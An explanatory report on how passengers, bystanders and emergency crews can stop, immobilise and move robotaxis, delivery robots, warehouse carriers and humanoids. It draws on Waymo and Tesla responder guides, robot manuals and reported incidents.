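A sensor that detects breathing could also help dispatchers. If it let staff rule out 80% of the healthy sleepers, Austin's 99 calls would fall to about 22. If it also wrongly cleared one ill passenger in 20, it would miss one about every five years at Austin's rate of roughly four ill passengers a year. Staff couldn't rely on breathing alone, because a person who has had a stroke or taken an overdose may still be breathing.

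A sleeping passenger can't back up the driving system. In the flooded street, the taxi would have to detect the water itself, or somebody at the company would have to stop it. A car that detects an unresponsive passenger could alert staff while it is still moving and keep to slower roads, though staff would sometimes check needlessly on people who are only resting their eyes.

Small children may be unable to read a label, reach a ceiling button or work a hidden rear release. Making the release easier for a child to use also makes it easier to open the door by accident while the car is moving, so a car carrying a child needs a latch that resists opening at speed and releases easily once the car has stopped.

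Disabled passengers may be unable to complete a step that others barely notice. Tandon and colleagues point out that blind passengers may need sounds or vibrations to find and enter a driverless car, and that simplified instructions may help people with cognitive disabilities. Passengers may need similar help finding the stop control. A blind passenger needs a button with a distinctive shape in the same place in every car, which a flat touchscreen can't provide. A deaf passenger can't use a voice line to support staff, and a passenger with weak arms may not manage a firm pull. Offering the stop by touch, voice and phone helps all of them, provided that each method does exactly the same thing, so that nobody has to decide which to use.

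### Needless and malicious stops

Making a stop control easier to use also makes it easier to misuse. Washington's transit authority once kept quiet about its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. According to Perez, it ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Transport for London relies on penalties instead. Its byelaws forbid stopping an escalator except in an emergency, and offenders face a fine.

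The right balance depends on how often people press the button needlessly and how much harm that does. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025. If one passenger in 10,000 pressed a stop button out of curiosity, by mistake or as a joke, and one in a million really needed it, there would be 1,500 needless stops and 15 necessary ones. If one needless stop in 500 injured somebody, the button would cause three injuries a year, so it would have to prevent an injury in more than three of the 15 emergencies to be worthwhile.

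Making the stop gentler changes the result much more than hiding the button. If gentle braking cuts the risk to one injury in 5,000 needless stops, those stops cause about one injury every three years. Escalators already use a similar "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which brings the steps to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 m), but their emergency button stops them abruptly. Hiding the button reduces both needed and needless presses, and it probably deters people in danger more than pranksters, who have time to look for it.

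Penalties are easier to apply inside a robotaxi than on an escalator. Perez notes that when anyone present can stop a machine, it may be impossible to find out who did. A robotaxi company usually knows who booked the ride and has a camera in the cabin. It should charge only for clear abuse, and tell passengers so, because fear of a charge could stop someone from pressing the button in a real emergency.

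People outside the car can already misuse its ability to stop by stepping in front of it. One passenger in Berlin had watched pedestrians do this to the shuttle because they knew it would brake, and said he or she would do the same to test it. An external stop button would therefore give an attacker little new power to halt a slow car from the front. But the button would also work from the side or behind, and if it latched, the car would stay stopped after the attacker released it.

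For a delivery robot at walking pace, that is a minor drawback compared with the benefit of letting a bystander free somebody's foot. For a car with a passenger inside, pressing the outside control could stop the car only until staff have checked the cameras and spoken to the people present. Staff could then release the car if they see an attack, or keep it stopped if somebody is under the wheels. The delay still helps an attacker, and the arrangement fails if no staff answer. In that case the car should stay where it is, because driving over a trapped person is worse than leaving a passenger behind locked doors.

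## Letting police and firefighters immobilise and move a vehicle

A police officer or firefighter who reaches a stopped robotaxi has to make sure it stays stopped before anyone works around it, and often has to move it soon afterwards. The operator's published first responder interaction plan explains to emergency crews how to recognise, immobilise, open and move its vehicles. Texas requires every commercial operator to file such a plan, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles handout *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026).

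A crew can keep either Waymo's Jaguar or Tesla's Cybercab still without asking the company, but can't drive it away without the company's consent.

### Keeping a Jaguar still

Opening any door is the quickest way to keep Waymo's Jaguar from driving itself. If the doors are locked, Waymo tells crews to ask its staff by phone to unlock them, provided there is time and no smoke, fire or sign of the battery heating up. Otherwise, it tells them to break a window. The car also won't drive itself in Park, with the parking brake on or after an airbag has gone off, but crews can't use Park or the parking brake until remote staff authorise manual mode.

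The door has to stay open until the crew has turned the car off or cut its 12-volt supply. A colleague might easily shut it out of habit, so it is worth wedging the door as well as chocking the wheels.

Crews who can't wait for manual mode can cut the vehicle's power without making a phone call. They open the bonnet with a release inside the cabin, to the left of the steering wheel. Under the bonnet, they take off a trim panel and cut a piece out of two cables: the 12-volt battery's negative cable and the cable from a converter that runs on the high-voltage battery. The converter could presumably keep the 12-volt system powered if the crew cut only the first cable. To isolate the high-voltage battery, they lift the rear seat, turn a key underneath it anticlockwise and take the key out. An injured passenger on the back seat would prevent this last step.

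Waymo asks crews to open the luggage compartment before they cut the 12-volt supply, presumably because the compartment's electric latch stops working afterwards. This makes the job harder than necessary, because the latch doesn't work in autonomous mode either, so crews must first phone to have the car put in manual mode. If smoke is coming from the car, it is better to leave the compartment shut and cut the cables.

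The self-driving equipment has a separate 12-volt battery in that compartment, and it stays connected after the two cuts. Some sensors or computers may therefore still have power, although Waymo considers the cuts enough for the crew to close the door.

### Caging a Cybercab

Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) gives the steps in this order:

1. Call Tesla's support line, or speak to staff through the pillar beside the door, and ask them to immobilise the car.
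2. Cage the car by placing objects in front, behind and at the sides, where its cameras can see them.
3. Chock the wheels.
4. Open a cabin door and block it open. If somebody is aboard, unbuckling a seat belt also makes the car park.
5. If necessary, cut the cut loop, a marked low-voltage cable. Cutting it isolates the high-voltage battery from the motor.

Crews who can't reach Tesla should first surround the car with obstacles such as cones. This works because the driving system won't plan a path through obstacles it has detected, so it fails if smoke covers the cameras or the software misreads a cone. A fire engine parked across the front is more reliable because it also physically blocks the car. Nobody should act as one of the obstacles.

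Opening a door also relies on software, which has to register that the door is open and park the car. Chocks and a severed loop work regardless of the software. Chocks matter most if a crew suspects that the driving system is faulty, but somebody has to kneel beside a wheel to place them, which is presumably why Tesla puts the cage first.

Tesla tells crews to do little with the car until its staff confirm that the car is disabled. Tesla's four-page summary, the *Cybercab rescue sheet*, calls for confirmation only "whenever possible", which is the better rule when there is a fire or a trapped passenger.

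The car's lights are a poor substitute for that confirmation. The Autopian's *The First Responder’s Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released* quotes Tesla as saying that the hazard lights flash at about twice the normal rate when autonomous mode is off, but also that they flash rapidly when the car has a connection or hardware fault and is trying to pull over. A Cybercab with rapidly flashing lights may therefore still be driving itself. "Twice the normal rate" is also hard to judge without a second Cybercab for comparison.

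Tesla's other robotaxi, the Model Y, also displays SELF-DRIVING in blue on the front touchscreen while autonomous mode is on, according to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026). Tesla warns that the mode may still be on when the vehicle is not moving or shows no visible sign of it.

### The locked bonnet

The Cybercab's main cut loop is under the bonnet, on the passenger side. A crew that wants to cut it while the car still has low-voltage power runs into a chain of obstacles:

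- The bonnet has no handle for the crew to pull. Tesla tells them to call support, whose staff open it remotely.
- If staff can't open it remotely, Tesla sends a response team to the scene.
- A crew can open the bonnet themselves by connecting an external 48-volt supply, but only if the car has no low-voltage power. The 12-volt packs used to start ordinary cars won't work.
- The crew can't get round this by disconnecting the low-voltage battery, because that is under the bonnet too.

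The bonnet of a powered Cybercab with a broken radio link is therefore harder to open than that of one with a flat battery. Firefighters could probably force it, but Tesla gives no procedure for doing so, and the explosive actuators that lift the bonnet to protect pedestrians are near the base of the windscreen.

Crews can reach a second loop, behind the right-hand seat, from inside the vehicle by cutting into the trim behind the door pillar. To reach it from outside, they break a plastic cover, prise off a panel that holds a sensor and a camera, and get past two metal panels. Tesla says the outside route can be difficult and suggests the inside one if it isn't feasible. The outside route may also destroy a camera the crew needs for the badge check, though the opposite pillar has another.

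Suppose the remote opening takes two minutes when it works, and reaching the second loop through the trim takes five. If the remote opening fails, a crew that waited for it before starting on the trim needs seven minutes. A crew needs only five if one firefighter starts on the trim while another phones. Sometimes the bonnet will open and the crew will have ruined the trim unnecessarily, but that matters little in an emergency.

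Either loop needs two cuts, with the piece between them removed so the ends can't touch. Cutting the loop opens the heavy switches inside the high-voltage battery and removes power from the airbag circuit. The airbag controller keeps reserve power for about 10 seconds, and the high-voltage circuit takes two minutes to discharge. The battery itself stays charged, so crews still have to keep their tools away from it.

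Cutting the loop leaves the low-voltage battery connected, so the windows and seats may still work. To shut everything down, the crew also has to cut that battery's negative cable, which again requires opening the locked bonnet. Cutting only the negative cable isn't reliable, because the high-voltage system can feed the low-voltage one. A complete shutdown also disables the outside microphones and speakers, so the crew needs another way to talk to Tesla.

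A mechanical bonnet release in the cabin, like the Jaguar's, would remove most of these difficulties. A vandal who got inside could use it to disable the car, but they can already do that at the second loop.

### What each step needs

The table marks the steps that need a phone or other voice link, low-voltage power in the car, or the company's consent. Steps marked "None" need none of these, though they may need tools.

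| Task | Waymo's Jaguar | Tesla's Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Open an unlocked door from outside | No phone or consent | Power, for the door button |
| Have staff unlock a door | Phone, power, consent | Phone, power, consent |
| Break a window and reach inside | None | None |
| Cage the car | Not in the procedure | Power, for the cameras |
| Chock the wheels | None | None |
| Turn the car off with its own button | Phone, power, consent | Not in the procedure |
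| Cut the supply under the bonnet | No phone or consent | Phone, power, consent; if the car has no power, an external 48-volt supply |
| Isolate the high-voltage battery from the cabin | None | None |
| Drive the car away | Phone, power, consent | Phone, power, consent |
| Push the car by hand | Not in the procedure | Phone, power, consent |
| Winch or lift the car | None in an emergency | Phone, to confirm that it is immobilised |

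Crews can't be expected to memorise every company's procedures, even after training. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 interaction plans from 16 companies, and a crew may encounter any of the vehicles they cover. A few steps that work on every make, such as chocking the wheels and propping a door open, would be easier to remember than 18 procedures. The companies could also agree to put the cut loop in the same place on every vehicle.

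### Moving the car

Some ways of disabling a car also make it harder to move. Once a crew has cut the Cybercab's loop, the motor has no power and nobody can drive the car. If they also disconnect the low-voltage battery, the parking brake comes on and they can't push it either. A crew should therefore move the car first if it is only in the way, and cut the loop first if the car is burning or people are trapped inside.

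In the flooded street, the crew that has come to shut off the main should first move the empty car blocking its way. Tesla advises crews to take a submerged Cybercab out of the water before disabling it, and says that being in water does not increase the risk of shock from the car's body. If the flood has already knocked out the low-voltage power, the crew will need a winch to move the car.

The quickest option is often for the company to move the car remotely. eWeek's *Not So Autonomous* reports that Tesla's remote staff can take control of a car at 2 mph or below and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla told a US senator's office that this avoids waiting for a first responder or field worker to retrieve the car. For the Model Y, Tesla tells crews to ask for a remote move first and to request control of the vehicle only if that fails.

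*Don't Get in a Crash in a Cybercab*, from SchwarzTech, quotes the equivalent passage from the Cybercab's interaction plan, taken from the Texas public safety department's site. Crews can move the car with on-board controls and should ask Tesla for guidance. They must be in uniform and ready to show a badge or official identification to the camera on the door pillar. A Tesla employee then checks it and grants access to the controls.

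The last resort before towing is to push the car. According to Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla’s Cybercabs*, the plan allows this when there is little risk of fire or high voltage and the low-voltage power still works. The car has to be in Neutral or Tow Mode, because otherwise the turning wheels make the motor act as a generator, which can overheat it. The car has no steering wheel, so the crew steers by turning the front tyres by hand.

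Suppose the car weighs 1,300 kg and the road slopes at 5%. Pushing it uphill takes several people, because the force needed is about 830 newtons, roughly 190 to overcome the tyres' rolling resistance and 640 for the slope. Downhill, the car would start rolling by itself and reach 5 mph after about 7 m. Tesla says the parking brake comes on above that speed, so a runaway car should stop, but it could hurt someone in front of it before then. The crew should push from behind or the sides and keep the downhill side clear.

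The Jaguar is simpler to move once remote staff have authorised manual mode, because an officer can get in and drive it like any other car. Waymo tells crews who can't reach it to clear the road by whatever means are appropriate, and accepts that this will probably damage the sensors.

### A touchscreen in place of a steering wheel

The Cybercab's on-board control is a virtual joystick. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* describes a grey box in a corner of the touchscreen that a person apparently swipes up and down to drive forwards and backwards, and sideways to steer. Separate buttons stop the car and sound the horn.

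MarketScale's *Tesla's Cybercab is live in Austin* points out that when an ordinary vehicle's automation fails, somebody can often still steer it, brake and clear the lane. In a Cybercab, whatever replaces those manual controls has to work during a crash, a power loss or a network outage.

The touchscreen is least dependable after a crash. Tesla warns that it may not work then because the car may have lost low-voltage power, and advises against reconnecting that power. A steering wheel mechanically linked to the front wheels would still turn them without power while others pushed the car. Wet or gloved fingers may not register properly on glass, and a driver can't find the joystick by feel while watching the road. But a car that has stalled at a junction without crashing usually has power, and moving it 20 m at walking pace takes little skill.

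According to Tesla's documents, its staff move the car remotely where they can, so firefighters should seldom need the joystick, and the company offers training to crews who might. This does little to help a crew when the remote link is broken, because the badge check also needs that link.

The crew may also have to close the doors before the car will move. TechSpot's *Tesla Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals* describes a prompt beside the joystick to close the cabin doors. If so, closing them would undo the step that kept the car from driving itself, so the crew should do it only after Tesla has confirmed that autonomous mode is off.

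A physical control might suit crews better, because a firefighter could use it in gloves and without looking down. In *Next Generation Steering Device*, a thesis written with the safety supplier Autoliv, Xie and Lin set out to design a fallback steering device with which first responders could reposition a stalled robotaxi. Tesla already fits some test Cybercabs with pedals and a wheel that steers electronically, so a plug-in controller in a locked compartment looks feasible, though it would still need the car's power.

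### Three cases by the clock

Reported times for taking over or moving a driverless car range from nearly a minute to half an hour, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Place and date | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, June 2023 | Getting the car into manual mode | Over 8 minutes |
| Interstate 280 near Redwood City, August 2025 | Relocating the car | About 30 minutes |
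| Austin, March 2026 | Disengaging the system and driving the car off the street | Nearly 1 minute |
| Austin, March 2026 | The whole episode, by Waymo's account | Under 3 minutes |

The Redwood City delay started when the highway patrol had turned all the traffic around and a Waymo employee explained that the company's car couldn't turn around, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*. The employee wanted the officers to drive it away and arrange transport for its passenger. Both tasks took officers away from the emergency, although Waymo has its own roadside team. The half hour may include time spent finding someone free to drive, so it isn't evidence that authorisation was slow.

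In Austin, the car was blocking an ambulance at the scene of the mass shooting. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that an officer in contact with Waymo took nearly a minute to disengage the system and drive the car into a parking garage. If the whole episode lasted almost three minutes, about two passed before the officer began. A faster identity check could have saved only part of that final minute, but knowing immediately how to reach Waymo might have saved more.

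The ambulance took another route. AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Obstructed Ambulance Responding to Austin Mass Shooting* (2026) adds that the emergency medical service saw no significant effect on patient care. It also mentions video that reportedly showed the car inching forward as police arrived. That risk of movement is a reason for responders to open a door before standing in front of the car.

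A fire department battalion chief told The Austin Chronicle that police and fire crews used hand signals for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, to try to direct Waymo vehicles southbound. The chief said the cars moved only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote staff. Waymo says its cars are designed to respond to customary instructions from first responders, so the crews had reason to keep trying, but they would have done better to signal for perhaps 20 seconds and then call.

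TechCrunch identified at least six cases in which first responders had to move Waymo's cars. That count comes from one news investigation, and we can't calculate a rate from it without knowing how many emergencies the cars encountered. The fall from eight minutes to one does not establish an improvement, because there were few cases and people timed them differently. Companies could show whether times have improved by publishing, for every call, the time until staff answered, the time until they authorised manual mode and the time until the road was clear.

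### Identity checks against delay

Both companies want to know who is asking before their staff hand over a car's controls, because an impostor could steal the car, kidnap a passenger or use even an empty car as a weapon. This check delays every genuine crew, although impostors are rare.

Suppose a company gets 1,000 requests a year, two of them from impostors, and each check takes 45 seconds. If one genuine request in 20 comes from a crew whose route to an emergency is blocked, the checks delay emergency responses by a total of about 37 minutes a year and prevent up to two thefts. Most of that delay would do no harm, but a few minutes of it might hold up help for somebody who has stopped breathing, which would be worse than having a taxi stolen.

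Tesla's badge check may also stop fewer impostors than it seems to. A convincing badge and uniform are not hard to buy, and an employee looking through a camera can't tell a real badge from a good copy without a list to check it against. For its Model Y, Tesla also asks for the caller's name, agency, badge number and location, but this helps only if somebody verifies them. The uniform rule could also turn away a plain-clothes detective, and a firefighter's badge may be hidden under protective clothing.

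Passengers can also gain access to manual controls they shouldn't have. TechSpot reports that a Cybercab passenger got in, found the manual-driving screen already open, and tried it despite suspecting that it wasn't meant to be visible. Jalopnik says that two riders who posted videos of the joystick could not move the car with it, so a further lock apparently prevented them. Even so, no passenger should have seen that screen, and its exposure left the lock as the only safeguard.

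Other operators have made different choices. Bot Auto's *First Responder Interaction Plan*, for a driverless lorry, lists pulling out the parking-brake buttons and shifting to neutral as ways to disengage the system. A crew in the cab can do this without making a call, but presumably so can anyone else who gets in. Motional (2026) makes staff in the front seat or in a following car the first contact for emergency crews, so nobody has to prove their identity over a camera, but this requires an employee for every car or two. Cruise planned to give trained responders access to its cars so that they could move them manually (Teague, *GM's Cruise Robotaxi Workaround Has First Responders Moving Wayward Autonomous Cars*).

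A shared key would work without a phone or a network, but a single stolen key would open the whole fleet. If a region issued 20,000 keys and crews lost 1% of them each year, 200 would go missing each year. Electronic keys that expire at the end of each shift reduce this risk, because a lost one is useless by the next day. But the fire station has to renew them every shift, and a crew from another county may not have one.

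A code from the emergency dispatcher looks better than a badge held up to a lens, because the dispatcher already knows which crew is at which address. The dispatcher's computer could generate the code from the car's number, the current time and a secret shared with the company, and the car could check it without a network connection. A code that works for only one car for ten minutes would be little use to a thief. The crew would still need its own radio to receive the code, and the dispatch centre would have to protect the secret.

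Such a code matters most when the company's phone line is busy. After San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, Waymo cited a surge in remote assistance requests, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. A crew with a valid code would not have to wait behind those requests.

The companies could also require less proof of identity when a crew asks for only limited control. A limit of 5 mph would be enough for clearing a junction. Staff could grant that at once and check the caller's identity while the car is moving. An impostor could then travel only about 100 m during a 45-second check before staff stopped the car. The car should keep braking for pedestrians during the move, and it should stop automatically if the link fails, unless the crew has entered a dispatcher's code. Full manual mode in a Jaguar, which can reach motorway speed, justifies the slower check. Any request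 to move a car with a passenger inside also justifies it, unless the passenger is in danger where the car stands.

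## Stopping robots that work without an attendant

Police and firefighters can open a robotaxi's door to keep it from driving off, but a delivery robot or humanoid has no cabin door. The people nearest to it are often pedestrians, patients or shoppers who have never seen its manual. Their options depend mostly on the robot's weight, whether it has moving limbs and whether its maker put a stop button within reach.

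### Delivery robots on the pavement

Delivery robots mostly meet pedestrians, cyclists and people in wheelchairs. NJDOT BPRC, New Jersey's bicycle and pedestrian resource center, describes robots in Jersey City that weigh up to 55 pounds (25 kg) and reach 5 mph (2.2 m/s). A robot of that weight and speed has about 63 joules of kinetic energy. An adult can stop it in half a metre by pushing back with 125 newtons, the force needed to hold up 13 kg, if its motors aren't still driving it forward.

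In October 2025, one of these robots, run by Avride, hit a cyclist in a bike lane. The cyclist suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone. The robot appeared to drive away immediately, but a bystander stopped it. A stop button on its body would have made it easier to stop, but the robot should also have stopped by itself after the collision.

A child or a wheelchair user may be unable to hold a robot back, and stopping it doesn't always help them. If a stopped robot blocks the pavement, a scooter user needs it to move aside. In Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025), a man in West Hollywood says a Serve Robotics delivery robot repeatedly cut him off before it collided with his mobility scooter. The company replied that the robot had tried to give way and then stopped completely.

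Serve relies on remote staff in its operations centres, who can pause, reroute or disable a robot at any hour, according to Diaz in *Introducing Our First Responder Interaction Plan (FRIP)*. Remote staff can also cause accidents. After two delivery robots crashed into Chicago bus shelters in March 2026, GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* attributed one crash to sensor failures and the other to a remote operator's decision.

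Emergency crews have had trouble getting delivery robots to leave. In 1st Responder News' *Automated Delivery Robot disrupts Jersey City Fireground Activity*, Battalion Chief Richard Gorman describes a robot that drove into a fire scene while his crew was lowering a 35-foot ladder near power lines. The firefighters had strung caution tape at chest height, above the robot's field of view. They stopped work and watched the robot turn back and forth looking for a way out, then moved the ladder and a hose so it could leave. The robot company's logistics manager said the robot would have recognised a traffic cone.

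Police in Chandler, Arizona, had a similar problem during an armed operation. According to *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation*, an article that Officer.com produced with AI tools and then edited, a DoorDash robot kept moving towards the police perimeter after officers told it to turn round. A technician eventually took it away in a truck. In Hollywood, two robots that appeared to belong to Serve stopped facing each other beside emergency workers helping a man in distress. Futurism reports that about half a minute passed before one backed out.

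A person who finds no stop button on a delivery robot should put a solid object, such as a cone or a suitcase, in its path at sensor height and then call the company. Lifting a light robot also works, but Starship's *Robot FAQs* gives its robots' speed as 4 mph, and Starship warns that a loud siren sounds if somebody tries to pick one up. The siren deters thieves, but it may also startle someone into dropping a robot they are lifting off a child's foot.

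### Carriers in warehouses, hospitals and hotels

Nobody can hold back a loaded warehouse carrier by hand. The *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual* covers Omron's HD-1500, which carries up to 1,500 kg. At 1.5 m/s, a full load alone has about 1,700 joules of kinetic energy, 27 times as much as the Jersey City robot.

Omron fits two stop buttons on each side of the carrier and a fifth on the operator panel. A worker walking alongside the carrier can easily reach one, but a worker it is pushing against a rack may not be able to. For that worker, a bumper that stops the carrier on contact is more useful than another button. If there is a fire or collision near the charging station, Omron also requires workers to turn off the station's power, because the carrier's stop buttons don't do that.

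Bear Robotics' *How to Use*, a guide to the company's carriers, advises users to press the stop button if a person or object suddenly appears in front of the robot. This is reasonable for someone with a hand on the machine, but a colleague 3 m away needs about two seconds to walk to the button, and a carrier moving at 1 m/s travels 2 m in that time. The carrier's sensors therefore have to handle sudden obstacles. The button is more useful when the carrier keeps pushing against something or drives off in the wrong direction.

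Warehouse staff can learn where a robot's emergency button is, but the nearest person in a hospital corridor may be a visitor or a patient on crutches, and in a hotel it may be a guest. SLAMTEC's *hotel delivery robot user manual* shows a 68 kg robot with an emergency button that stops it and a separate brake release that lets it roll, both on its body. A guest could reach both but would need a label to tell them apart.

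If a carrier has no stop button within reach, the safest response is usually to step out of its path and block its way with a closed door or a chair. A carrier with working sensors should then wait.

The stop button on Segway's Nova Carter disconnects the motors, but the robot may still coast, or roll if it is on a slope. Ignoring friction, it could reach about 1.7 m/s, a very brisk walking pace, after rolling 3 m down a 5% slope. Brakes that lock when power is cut prevent this, but they also make it harder to push the robot off someone it has trapped.

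### Humanoids in shops and homes

The person nearest to a humanoid may be a customer with no employee to ask for help. *A New Store in Hong Kong Has No Human Employees* (Landymore, 2026) describes a 24-hour convenience store run by a single humanoid. In a home, the nearest person may be a child.

The manual for a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company UBTECH describes two ways to stop it. If the robot's movements get out of control, the user presses the "C" button on the remote, which stiffens all the joints. If that doesn't work in time, the user presses an emergency stop button on the robot's back. But UBTECH also tells people to keep out of reach of the arms and legs while the robot is moving. A hand at the end of a 0.6 m arm that swings at 3 radians per second moves at 1.8 m/s, so it can travel 0.6 m in a third of a second. A dancing robot may also turn round just as somebody reaches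 for the button.

The remote for Unitree's R1 humanoid may be slow to stop the robot. The *R1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, a reseller, describes the emergency stop as holding two buttons together for more than five seconds. If the robot doesn't respond until then, it could walk 5 m at 1 m/s. The long press presumably guards against accidental stops, which can make a legged robot fall. A guarded button would also guard against accidental stops, without the delay.

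The reseller also says that untrained people should not operate the R1. MYBOTSHOP's *G1 User Manual* gives the same rule for a second Unitree humanoid, and says operators should learn the emergency stop before switching the robot on. This is sound advice in a laboratory, but a shop can't train every customer, and the trained employee may be in the stockroom with the remote.

Even employees may struggle to stop a robot. In early 2026, a humanoid at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, danced into a table and scattered plates and chopsticks. In *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, Jacobs describes a video of an employee trying to restrain the robot while using her phone, apparently to find the controls in its app. Two colleagues joined her, but the robot's arms kept moving. Nobody was hurt, though a hot pot table can have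 boiling broth on it.

Accounts differ on what went wrong. Ngo (2026), in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao*, cites an employee who told The Mercury News that somebody had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance. ABC7's *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) also reports that staff blamed human error, and adds that the robot has gone back to work. ThePrint quotes the company, which denied that the robot had malfunctioned and said a guest had asked for it to come closer than usual. An entry in OECD's *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* (2026) describes the episode as a malfunction or a loss of control, but its summary is AI-generated.

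The employees' account and the company's can both be true, because the robot may have performed the dance correctly but too close to a table. If so, better balance or perception software would have made little difference, but a stop control in the employee's hand could have ended the dance within a second or two.

Without such a control, people near a humanoid should move out of its reach and take children and hot food with them. Holding its arms exposes them to the joints, and pushing it may make matters worse, because a legged robot may step or swing a leg to keep its balance. Ameesha S's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store* describes a video in which a humanoid appears to kick a man who has pushed it. Such a balancing movement might explain the apparent kick, though some viewers thought the robot was defending itself and others wondered whether someone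 was controlling it remotely.

Police have sometimes removed robots. Jacobs reports that officers in Macau escorted one away after it startled an elderly woman, and *Rogue bot* (WJG, 2026) mentions another that police in Cologne seized over alleged inappropriate behaviour. Neither robot seems to have been attacking anybody when police stepped in, so we can learn little from these cases about stopping a robot that is moving violently.

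### Choosing a control for strangers

| Control | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Button on the body | Somebody within arm's length | Moving limbs are in the way, or the button is on the far side |
| Hand-held remote | A charged battery, a radio link and a person who knows the buttons | It is in a drawer, out of range or meant for another robot |
| Fixed button on the wall | A link to every robot in the area | The robot has left the area, or the stop halts robots that people need |
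| Voice or gesture | Microphones or cameras, and software that recognises the command | Noise, smoke, an unfamiliar accent or a frozen computer |
| Remote employee | A network link and somebody free to answer | The accident is over before the employee acts |

For a delivery robot or a carrier, a button on the body is the best choice. People will look there first, the robot has no limbs to strike them, and the button can be wired directly to the motor power. It should be on at least two sides, because a person whose foot is trapped under a wheel can't walk round to the other side.

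The stop button for a humanoid robot in a shop is better placed on a wall than on the robot's back. Someone standing 1.5 m from the robot could reach its back in about one second and a wall button 4 m away in about three. The robot might damage more goods in those extra two seconds, but the person would be moving away from its arms. The button should make the robot crouch before cutting its power, and the robot should also stop if it loses the button's radio signal.

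A remote works well for an employee who wears it on a belt or wrist. According to Unitree's *Go1 User Manual* (2021), each remote for the Go1 robot dog stops only the robot it is paired with, and the user must be within 10 m, with no obstacles or electromagnetic interference. But if a shop has five of these robots and keeps the remotes in one box, a person who grabs one at random has a one in five chance of stopping the right robot. Matching colours on each robot and its remote would help.

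Voice commands and gestures are worth trying because they are easy and let people keep their distance, but nobody should depend on them. The robot in Chandler didn't respond to police commands. Gorman says some of the more advanced delivery robots respond to hand signals, though only within range of their sensors. He includes a stop gesture in his short guide for crews.

He also complains that remote staff take a long time to override a robot because they first try to find out how it got into trouble. They should pause it as soon as a caller reports danger, and investigate afterwards. A needless pause on an ordinary pavement only delays a meal, but a robot in the middle of a road crossing should clear the road before it pauses.

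### What a dedicated button holder adds

The dance workshops in *Somatic Safety* provide some of the best evidence on what a watcher contributes. Dancers improvised with two connected robot arms over five three-day workshops. One dancer guided the first arm, and the second arm copied its movements beside another dancer. A separate person held the button for each arm, while other people ran the software and repositioned the robots.

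The researchers describe one emergency stop, and their video of it shows how the danger developed. Somebody had mistakenly played a recording from one robot arm on the other. A dancer was leaning back on cushions beside the moving arm, with their prostheses off, and the woman holding the stop button had her hand ready.

- At 12 seconds, the button holder shifted her gaze to follow the end of the arm as it moved lower.
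- At 20 seconds, the dancer drew both arms in and glanced at her. The person running the software made a worried noise and stood up.
- At 27 seconds, the robot arm changed direction and moved quickly towards the dancer's legs.
- At 29 seconds, it came close to the dancer's left thigh, and the button holder pressed the button.

People had therefore begun to react 9 to 17 seconds before the stop, communicating through glances, movements and noises rather than speech. But the final movement towards the dancer's legs lasted only about two seconds. The button holder could act in that time because her hand was already over the button, whereas someone 3 m away would have spent those two seconds walking to it.

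The dancer and the person at the computer both noticed the problem, and they might have done so even if nobody had been holding the button. But the dancer was lying back with no button, and the person at the computer was still trying to work out what was happening. Each might also have expected the other to act.

In another video, a robot arm touched a dancer's back while the button holder watched in distress with her hand over the button. She later explained that she didn't press it because she believed the dancer was taking the risk on purpose. Her decision was probably right, since the dancer had enjoyed the improvisation and knew how to drop out of the arm's way. A stranger in a restaurant would find it much harder to tell a lively dance from a malfunction.

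The button holder in the emergency also worried that she had not pressed the button properly. Holders should therefore practise on the real button beforehand, which takes only a few minutes.

The researchers selected three examples from 60 video clips and did not compare sessions with and without a button holder, so their study cannot show how many injuries the role prevents. It does suggest that a business should assign the role when a robot is doing something risky. If a restaurant robot dances for three minutes ten times a day, an employee would spend half an hour a day standing by with the remote, which is a small burden compared with the harm of a customer being burned. Watching a robot that stacks shelves all night would take as much work as stacking them by hand, so that robot needs slow, weak arms and sensors that stop it on contact.

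### Freeing a person whom a robot has pinned

When the button holder cut the power, the arm locked with a loud clunk. If it had already reached the dancer's thigh, it might have held the leg against the cushions. The researchers note that the cushions they had added for safety may have made it harder for the dancer to get away.

When a robot arm loses power, spring brakes lock it in place so that a raised arm doesn't fall. A person caught between the arm and a wall therefore stays caught after somebody presses the emergency stop. Pulling at the arm may not help, because the brakes are strong enough to hold the arm and its load.

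ISO 10218-1 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2011 edition, since revised, requires that the robot's joints can be moved without drive power in an emergency, by one person where practicable. The controls must be easy to reach but protected against accidental use. The instructions must explain the procedure and warn that gravity and released brakes can create new hazards.

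To meet this requirement, some makers fit a button that supplies low-voltage current to the brake's electromagnet, which releases the brake by pulling against its spring. The button doesn't work if somebody has also cut that supply, unless the robot has a backup battery. Others provide a lever or tool for releasing the brake at each joint by hand. Some use a clutch instead, which slips under a hard push. It needs no tool, but a helper may not be strong enough to make it slip.

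Releasing the wrong joint can drop the arm on the person underneath. A uniform arm 1.2 m long that weighs 20 kg and sticks out horizontally from its shoulder joint needs about 98 newtons of support at the tip. A 5 kg object in the gripper raises this to 147 newtons, the weight of 15 kg. If nobody supports the empty arm, its tip falls 30 cm in about a fifth of a second and lands at 3 m/s.

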